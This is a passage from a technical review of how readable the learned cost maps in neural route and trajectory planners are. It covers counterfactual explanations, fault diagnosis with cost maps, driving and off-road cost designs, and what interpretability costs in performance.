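On one Warcraft map, the policy's route ran along the edge of a grey mountain to the bottom of the map. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues asked for a similar map on which a diagonal path across the mountain would have a lower cost than this route. Their search method, CF-OPT, extended the mountain to the bottom edge and changed nothing else, so the original route also had to cross the mountain. For another map, the search removed a forest from the left edge.

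These answers refer to objects in the image, which a list of cost changes can't do. In the ε-explanations for one map, small changes to the forest in the centre were enough to make the current route 30, 50 or 70 per cent more expensive than the best one. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues suggest using such results to decide which parts of the input to check most carefully.

Some routes have no absolute explanation. In a packing problem, a linear prediction model with very few input features could produce only a limited range of values, and none of them made certain alternative solutions the best. The search then ran to its limit of 6,000 steps without finding an explanation. Absolute explanations also took longer to find as path problems grew from 2 by 2 to 10 by 10 nodes, because the alternative has to be better than a rapidly growing number of routes. Relative and ε-explanations scaled well.

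An explanation from CF-OPT depends on the autoencoder as well as the policy, so an autoencoder trained on other maps or with another α could produce a different change for the same question. Restricting the search to plausible images also hides the cost network's sensitivity to invisible changes. An engineer needs the plausible version to check whether the network recognizes mountains, but the naive one to study the effects of attacks or camera noise.

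The Warcraft experiments are also simpler than a policy for a game like Chaser, because their start and goal are fixed. In the neuro-algorithmic policy, altering a frame could move the predicted start or goal as well as change the costs. The engineer would have to hold the start and goal fixed to isolate the effect on the costs.

### Using a cost map to find a fault

A cost map can help engineers find out why a policy fails, even if they can't explain every number in it. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026) does this for a system called LeWM. LeWM encodes each image as a list of 192 numbers and predicts how actions will change that list. Its planner samples many action sequences and favours those whose predicted end is closest, in straight-line distance, to the encoded goal. The planner is sampling-based rather than combinatorial,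 and the cost applies to where a sequence ends rather than to each cell along a path.

In the TwoRoom test task, a dot has to move from one room to another through a doorway. LeWM succeeded in 91 per cent of cases when the goal was 25 steps away but in only 27 per cent when it was 75 steps away. In every failed run, the dot got stuck in a region far from the goal.

To find the cause, You and colleagues placed the dot at every point of a fine grid, encoded each image and calculated its cost. The map had a low-cost region around the goal, as it should, but it also had low-cost regions far from the goal, which had trapped the planner. For one start and goal, they compared the costs with the length of the shortest possible path. Within 12 pixels of the goal, ranking positions by cost gave nearly the same order as ranking them by path length, with a rank correlation of 0.91 (1 would be a perfect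 match). Over the whole map, the correlation was −0.17.

The map showed where the fault was but not its cause. The encoder might have lost the dot's position, or straight-line distance might have been the wrong way to compare encodings. Further analysis showed that the encodings still contained the position. You and colleagues then replaced the straight-line distance with the shortest path through a graph of encoded training images, where edges join only close neighbours. Success at 75 steps rose to about 95 per cent without retraining.

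This diagnosis was possible because the researchers could calculate what the cost should have been at every position. There is no such reference for a robot's camera images of open country, so an unexpected low-cost region might be a fault or a good path that the engineer hadn't noticed.

### Tests with human readers

In a user study by Brandão and colleagues, people found explanations of routes based on terrain changes more satisfying than ones based on costs, and understood the maps better with them. This suggests that showing someone the total costs of two routes may not be the most helpful way to explain the choice, although it answers the question exactly.

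Brandão, Canal and colleagues (2021) studied motion planners that explain why they returned one trajectory and not another, and their work included a user study. *Why Did My Robot Choose This Path?* (2024) applied inverse optimization to off-road navigation and gave explanations in terms of elevation, obstacles and what the robot can do. In a short user study, these explanations helped people understand the planning process.

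These studies tested explanations of planned routes, not whether people can read a cost map that a neural network has learned from an expert's paths. No published study seems to have tested that. Vivier-Ardisson and colleagues used automatic measures, not people, to judge whether their altered maps were plausible. A suitable experiment would show one group the image and the plan, show another group the cost map as well, and compare how often each group predicts the policy's next mistake.

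## What makes cost maps easier to read, and at what price?

Until someone runs such an experiment, designers who want a readable cost map have to rely on how they build and train it. They can train the costs to predict something people can name, such as an obstacle or a loss of speed, or they can write part of the cost by hand. Either choice restricts what the network can learn, so it could also make the plans worse. The main test cases are self-driving cars, which mostly score a set of sampled trajectories, and off-road robots, which search a graph with a combinatorial algorithm.

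### Cost volumes for driving

Researchers in this area have used the word "interpretable" since *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner* (2021), which first appeared at a conference in 2019. Its network takes in laser scans and a detailed road map, and outputs a space-time cost volume, which is a cost map for each moment of the next few seconds. The planner adds up the costs along each trajectory in a proposed set and picks the one with the lowest total. It can't pick a trajectory outside that set, even if one has a lower total.

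Training goes through this scoring step and pushes the network to give the human driver's trajectory a lower cost than the proposals. But one trajectory passes through only a small part of the volume, so learning from this loss alone is slow and difficult. The designers therefore added a perception loss, which trains the network to detect other road users and forecast their motion. They say it speeds up learning and makes the intermediate results interpretable. However, this loss gives a meaning only to the detections, not to the costs. An engineer may see that the network has detected a van and that the cost beside it is high, but the design doesn't require the high cost to result from the detection.

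Sadat, Casas and colleagues made that connection explicit in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (2020). Their network predicts which kinds of road user will occupy each place, and the planner uses these predictions directly as a cost. They still trained the whole network on human driving, and report that it imitated people better than the leading planners of the time while producing much safer trajectories. *MP3* (2021) also derives its costs from predicted occupancy, and predicts the road layout itself. Its displays show a random selection of sampled trajectories, coloured from blue for the lowest cost to red for the highest, so a viewer can compare the chosen trajectory with some the planner rejected.

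*Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) also calls its cost map interpretable, but trains it on expert trajectories alone. The network produces one map from camera images, and the planner adds up the map's costs along each of 1,000 template trajectories. The probability of each template falls exponentially with its total cost, and training raises the probability of the expert's. If all templates have the same number of points, adding a constant to every cell changes none of these probabilities. The map is easy to display, but training leaves its values as loosely determined as those of any network that learns only from paths.

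### Rules, learned costs and a mixture of both

*PLAN-S* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the cost of each cell into four named channels: moving obstacles, areas off the road, fixed obstacles and drivability. It adds these channels to two existing driving networks without changing their perception layers. For one network, the training targets come from annotated road maps and vehicle positions. For the other, WoTE, they are smoothed versions of WoTE's own predictions about the scene, so the moving-obstacle channel learns to reproduce WoTE's estimates of where obstacles are.

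WoTE chooses among 256 fixed trajectories by giving each a score. PLAN-S adds up the three hazard channels along a trajectory, subtracts drivability, and averages over the trajectory's points to get a cost c. It then adds

λ · log(1 − σ(c))

to WoTE's score, where σ squeezes c into the range from 0 to 1 and λ sets the strength. The higher the cost, the more this term lowers the score. Training uses the channel targets and the final choice of trajectory together. An engineer can therefore calculate how much the costs took off a trajectory's score, but not why WoTE scored it highly to begin with.

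Qiu and colleagues compared a hand-written cost, a learned cost, and a hand-written cost with a learned correction. The table gives the driving score, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines safety, progress and comfort.

| Source of the cost map | Driving score |
|---|---|
| None (WoTE alone) | 88.29 |
| Hand-written rule | 89.36 |
| Rule plus learned correction | 88.88 |
| Learned | 89.07 |

A correction is attractive because a reader could display it separately and see where the network departs from the rule. But the mixture scored lowest of the three cost maps. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the two costs express different preferences, so adding them can disturb the ranking of trajectories. That may be right, but the three scores are within half a point of each other, and the researchers have left repeated training runs for future work.

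The averages also hide large differences between scenes. In scenes where WoTE alone scored below 70, it averaged 24, compared with 39 for the rule and 56 for the learned map. In the easiest scenes, the learned map scored about two points lower than the rule. Qiu and colleagues conclude that a learned cost can respond to context in difficult scenes, whereas a rule applies the same penalties everywhere.

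The result could also come from how the scenes were sorted. Because they were sorted by how badly WoTE did, any cost map that often overrides WoTE should do better than it where it was wrong and worse where it was right. Sorting the scenes by something independent of WoTE, such as the number of nearby vehicles, would help separate the two explanations.

In the other network, ResWorld, the cost map's clearest effect was to reduce the average collision rate from 0.157 to 0.137 per cent, and to 0.111 per cent when the map also accounted for driving style and the car's own motion. However, ResWorld outputs a trajectory directly and uses the map only through attention layers, so an engineer has no total cost to check.

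### A cost that the vehicle can measure

Singh, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *DGT-Map*, train off-road costs on a physical quantity. In a simulator, they command vehicles to drive at 5 metres per second and measure how far they actually get. If a vehicle falls short of the commanded distance by a fraction d, the cost of that stretch is

1 − e^(−4.5 · d²).

A vehicle that covers 80 per cent of the commanded distance gives a cost of 0.16, one that covers half gives 0.68, and one that doesn't move gives 0.99. A network learns to predict these values from the colour and shape of the ground, with a separate output for each vehicle. Readers can convert a displayed cost back into an approximate loss of motion, which they can't do with a cost learned from paths. The same sharp ridge has a low cost for a jeep and a high one for a long van, because the van gets stuck there.

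This training happens before any planning and uses no expert routes. As a result, it doesn't establish how long a detour is worth taking to avoid difficult ground. Singh and colleagues set that by hand. Their planner, Hybrid A*, searches combinations of short straight and curved moves that the vehicle can perform. For a move of length s onto ground with cost C, it charges

s · [1 + C · (1 + 150 · C)].

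A metre on which the vehicle covers 80 per cent of the commanded distance counts as about 5 metres of perfect ground, and a metre on which it covers half counts as about 70. The number 150 came from trial and error. Training on an expert's decisions would estimate this trade-off from the detours the expert takes. A reader of the map also needs to know the formula, because differences that look small on the map can be large for the planner.

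Singh and colleagues also keep impassable ground out of the cost map. A separate layer marks a cell as blocked if the height changes too steeply there or if no sensor has observed it. They set the steepness threshold as low as they could without blocking slopes that a vehicle can drive in at least one direction. The planner rejects any move through a blocked cell, and the costs apply only to the other cells.

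With two layers, a reader can tell whether the route avoided a place because it was impassable or because its cost was high. Impassable ground no longer needs a cost, which an expert's paths couldn't have determined anyway. If every way is blocked, the planner can report this instead of returning a route.

A vehicle may be able to drive down a slope but not up it, so DGT-Map produces eight cost maps, one for each direction of travel. A single map would be easier to read but couldn't show this difference. Singh and colleagues tested the average of the eight maps, a hand-written cost based on slope, and a version with no costs. The table gives the percentage of runs that reached the goal.

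| Costs given to the planner | Hill (20 runs) | Ridge (50 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight directional maps | 80 | 94 |
| One averaged map | 50 | 90 |
| Hand-written slope cost | 80 | 52 |
| Blocked cells only | 50 | 40 |

With averaging, 6 of the 20 runs on the hill failed because the planner sent the vehicle up a slope that it could only descend. Direction mattered much less on the ridge, where the danger was a sharp edge. The slope cost did well on the hill because it also distinguishes uphill from downhill, but it missed the edge on the ridge. All runs were simulated, with the vehicle's position known perfectly.

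### Costs from driven routes and terrain

In *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) compute costs from satellite images, aerial laser scans and public maps, for journeys beyond the range of a robot's own sensors. Their network has two outputs. The first uses the start and goal to predict which corridor a human driver would take. The second estimates how easily a vehicle can cross each cell, on a scale from 0 to 1, without being given the start or goal. The planner's cost is 1 minus this estimate, so the cost map can't encode the route for a particular journey.

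Nobody has measured how easy each cell is to cross, so Viswanath and colleagues train the second output on several rough targets. Mapped roads and trails have a target of 1, and ground that people have driven on has a target of 0.75. Another target falls with slope, from 1 on level ground to 0.84 at 15 degrees and 0.5 at 30 degrees. Others use abrupt changes in height and the strength of the laser reflection, which tends to be low over vegetation and water. The targets can conflict for the same cell, for instance where a trail climbs a steep bank, so they all have small weights in the loss. The resulting cost has a less precise meaning than the measured loss of motion in DGT-Map.

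This system trains its costs beforehand and plans with Yen's algorithm, a combinatorial method that returns the K lowest-cost routes. The extra routes also show a reader the costs of the best alternatives. In a field trial, the second route to one goal was longer than the first and had a 5.9 per cent higher cost per metre, because it crossed mixed vegetation instead of following a trail. When the robot met a heap of sand that was not on the map, the system raised the costs there and planned a new route.

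Viswanath and colleagues tested their costs on 356 routes that people had driven. For each, they computed four candidate routes and kept the one closest to the driven route. The average gap, measured by the Fréchet distance (roughly, the largest distance between two routes followed from start to finish), was 61.3 metres. It was 68.4 metres for a hand-designed cost tuned separately for each site, and 91.6 metres for Trailblazer, an earlier system that learned its costs through Yonetani and colleagues' differentiable planner.

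In these results, training beforehand had no downside. But Trailblazer differs in other ways, including how it processes the satellite images, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the training method contributed. Trailblazer's planner also comes from a method that rewards guidance maps, which need not represent terrain.

The same test also checks the maps themselves. If people choose sensible routes, those routes should cost nearly as little per cell on the map as the planner's own. The planner's routes cost 0.93 times as much per cell as the driven ones on the new map, but only 0.71 times as much on Trailblazer's. A map with the same cost everywhere would score a perfect 1, so this check is informative only alongside the gap between the planned and driven routes.

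In an ablation, Viswanath and colleagues compared the average ease of crossing on 73 pairs of routes, each with one route that people often drove and one that they seldom did. The difference was 0.200 with all the training targets and 0.019 with only the loss on driven corridors, and they conclude that such supervision is insufficient. But that loss acts on the corridor output, so nothing in this version trained the output that produces the costs. The nearly uniform map is therefore unsurprising, and it doesn't show what a cost map trained directly on routes would look like. A version that merged the two outputs and kept all the terrain targets had a difference of 0.094, which does support keeping the outputs separate.

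A designer can also define named terrain classes and still train the costs through the planner. *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021) does this on grids with cells such as wall, lava and lawn. One part of the model estimates the probability of each class in each cell, and another turns these probabilities into costs. Training then corrects the costs using subgradients from planning over the grid. The model learned higher costs for wall and lava than for lawn. It also outperformed DeepMaxEnt, another method for learning costs from demonstrations, on every reported measure. If a cell has a surprising cost, an engineer can check whether the model misclassified it.

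### Keeping predictions close to known costs

Where the training data include the true costs, a designer can train on these and still give decisions some weight. Lawless and Zhou do it in three steps. They fit an ordinary regression, calculate the regret of the decision that it leads to in each training example, and fit the regression again with the squared error of each example multiplied by

ν · regret + (1 − ν).

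With ν at 0.8, an example with no regret has a weight of 0.2 and one with a regret of 8 has a weight of 6.6. Without the second term, examples where the first regression already led to the right decision would drop out, because their regret is zero. The solver runs only between the two fits, so no substitute gradient is needed.

The target remains the true cost in every training example. This is meant to avoid models like the one in the two-edge example, where training on decisions gave a cost the wrong slope. For linear models that couldn't represent the true costs, reweighting reduced regret by 30 to 60 per cent compared with ordinary regression, and repeating the procedure reduced it almost no further. The results were comparable with SPO+, although Lawless and Zhou stopped SPO+ after five minutes and reported their own method with whichever of five values of ν did best on the test data.

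Their claim that the method is more interpretable than training on decisions rests on graphs of the two-edge example. They don't report how far the reweighted predictions were from the true costs in the larger experiments. Like SPO+, the method needs true costs, which demonstrations don't provide.

### Holding the scale steady

The plan doesn't depend on the scale of the costs, so the scale can drift during training. This drift makes maps hard to compare. It can also harm training, because blackbox differentiation and methods based on random noise work well only if the changes they make to the costs are in proportion to the costs.

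*Managing Solution Stability in Decision-Focused Learning with Cost Regularization*, published in January 2026, proposes two ways to prevent this. One is to divide the costs w by their length ‖w‖, as Sahoo and colleagues had done. The other is to use

w/(1 + ‖w‖/κ),

which keeps the length below a chosen limit κ. With κ at 100, a cost list of length 5 shrinks only to 4.8, while one of length 500 shrinks to 83. Neither changes the plan for given costs.

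The table shows the regret, in per cent, on three data sets for a shortest-path problem. Each method except regression has three results: without rescaling, with division by the length, and with the limit.

| Training method | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on true costs | 15.3 | 10.1 | 19.8 |
| SPO+ | 21.2 / 15.4 / 15.4 | 10.1 / 10.1 / 10.4 | 8.4 / 7.7 / 8.5 |
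| Random noise | 17.7 / 16.1 / 16.3 | 11.8 / 10.6 / 11.2 | 125.6 / 13.1 / 15.7 |
| Blackbox differentiation | 16.6 / 17.9 / 16.4 | 11.9 / 11.3 / 10.8 | 10.2 / 9.6 / 11.3 |

The largest improvement came with random noise on the third data set, where training had failed altogether. Both kinds of rescaling also cut the regret of SPO+ on the first data set by more than a quarter. The other changes were smaller, and some made the results worse. Across both types of problem, the limit reduced regret in 14 of 18 comparisons and dividing by the length did so in 12, so the paper's claim that the limit "consistently outperforms" the unmodified methods is too strong.

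These methods make cost maps only a little easier to read. The limit prevents extreme differences in scale between maps but allows smaller ones. Dividing by the length removes those too, but it makes the number in each cell depend on the costs in all the others. Neither method connects the costs to anything outside the planner.

### Do the reported numbers show a price?

Measuring how much a readability feature hurts performance requires training the same system with and without it. PLAN-S comes close to this comparison. When Qiu and colleagues removed the targets for the four channels and trained them through the choice of trajectory instead, the driving score was 89.11, compared with 89.07 with the targets. Naming the channels therefore made no measurable difference to the driving.

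WoTE's three hazard channels affect its scores only through their sum, so a network trained without targets could put a parked car in the off-road channel and drive exactly as well. Only the targets keep the channel labels accurate, which makes a large difference to anyone reading the map.

Abouelazm and colleagues argue that planners using earlier cost maps often followed the human driver's trajectory less closely than networks that output the car's next positions directly. They blame dense supervision, which trains a cost for every cell, including many that the car can't reach. In their view, this spreads the training signal too thinly, can make training less stable, and blurs the difference between reachable and unreachable places. Their network predicts costs only for 512 sampled trajectories that the car could drive. The planner blends similar trajectories, giving more weight to those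 with lower costs, and the network is trained through this blending step.

The new planner's trajectories were on average 0.71 metres from the human driver's, compared with 2.11 metres for ST-P3, an older planner with a dense cost map. The average was 0.61 metres for SparseDrive-S, which predicts positions directly and supplies the new planner's perception layers. The new planner was therefore 10 centimetres further from the human trajectory than SparseDrive-S, but its collision rate was no higher (0.07 per cent, compared with 0.08). It is unclear whether dense supervision caused ST-P3's poor result, because ST-P3 differs from the new planner in many other respects and Abouelazm and colleagues didn't test a dense version of their own planner.

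Without the dense map, the reader can see costs only along the sampled trajectories. The car drives a blend of these trajectories, and the planner estimates the blend's cost from their costs instead of computing it directly.

Abouelazm and colleagues ran a more direct test by varying how the costs are trained. Training requires the expert's trajectory to cost less than each sampled trajectory by a margin. The researchers based this margin on the sampled trajectory's distance from the expert's, on collisions and departures from the road, or on both. To measure how well the costs reflect danger, they calculated how often an unsafe trajectory costs more than a safe one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

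| Basis of the margin | Distance from human (m) | Collisions (%) | Danger ranking, benchmark | Danger ranking, German roads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the expert | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Collisions and leaving the road | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Both | 0.71 | 0.07 | 0.86 | 0.63 |

The margin based only on danger gives the cost its clearest meaning and the best ranking, but the car drives worse than with the combined margin. On the German roads, which the network had not trained on, its collision rate was 1.48 per cent, against 0.68 per cent with the combined margin. This is the best evidence in any of the driving studies that making the cost easier to interpret can make the driving worse. The combined cost is harder to interpret because a high value may mean that a trajectory is dangerous or merely unlike what a person would do.

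The last column shows the limits of both. Even with the combined margin, a safe trajectory on the German roads had a higher cost than an unsafe one in about 37 per cent of comparisons. Training had linked the costs to danger on the benchmark, but much of that link did not carry over to unfamiliar roads.

The results on solution stability allow another comparison where true costs are available. Regression, which trains the costs beforehand and ignores the decisions they lead to, did about as well as the best decision-based method on the first two data sets. On the third, which covers the same type of problem, its regret was 19.8 per cent, compared with 7.7 per cent for the best alternative. There is no comparable figure for off-road robots, because neither Viswanath and colleagues nor Singh and colleagues trained the same cost network both beforehand and through the planner.
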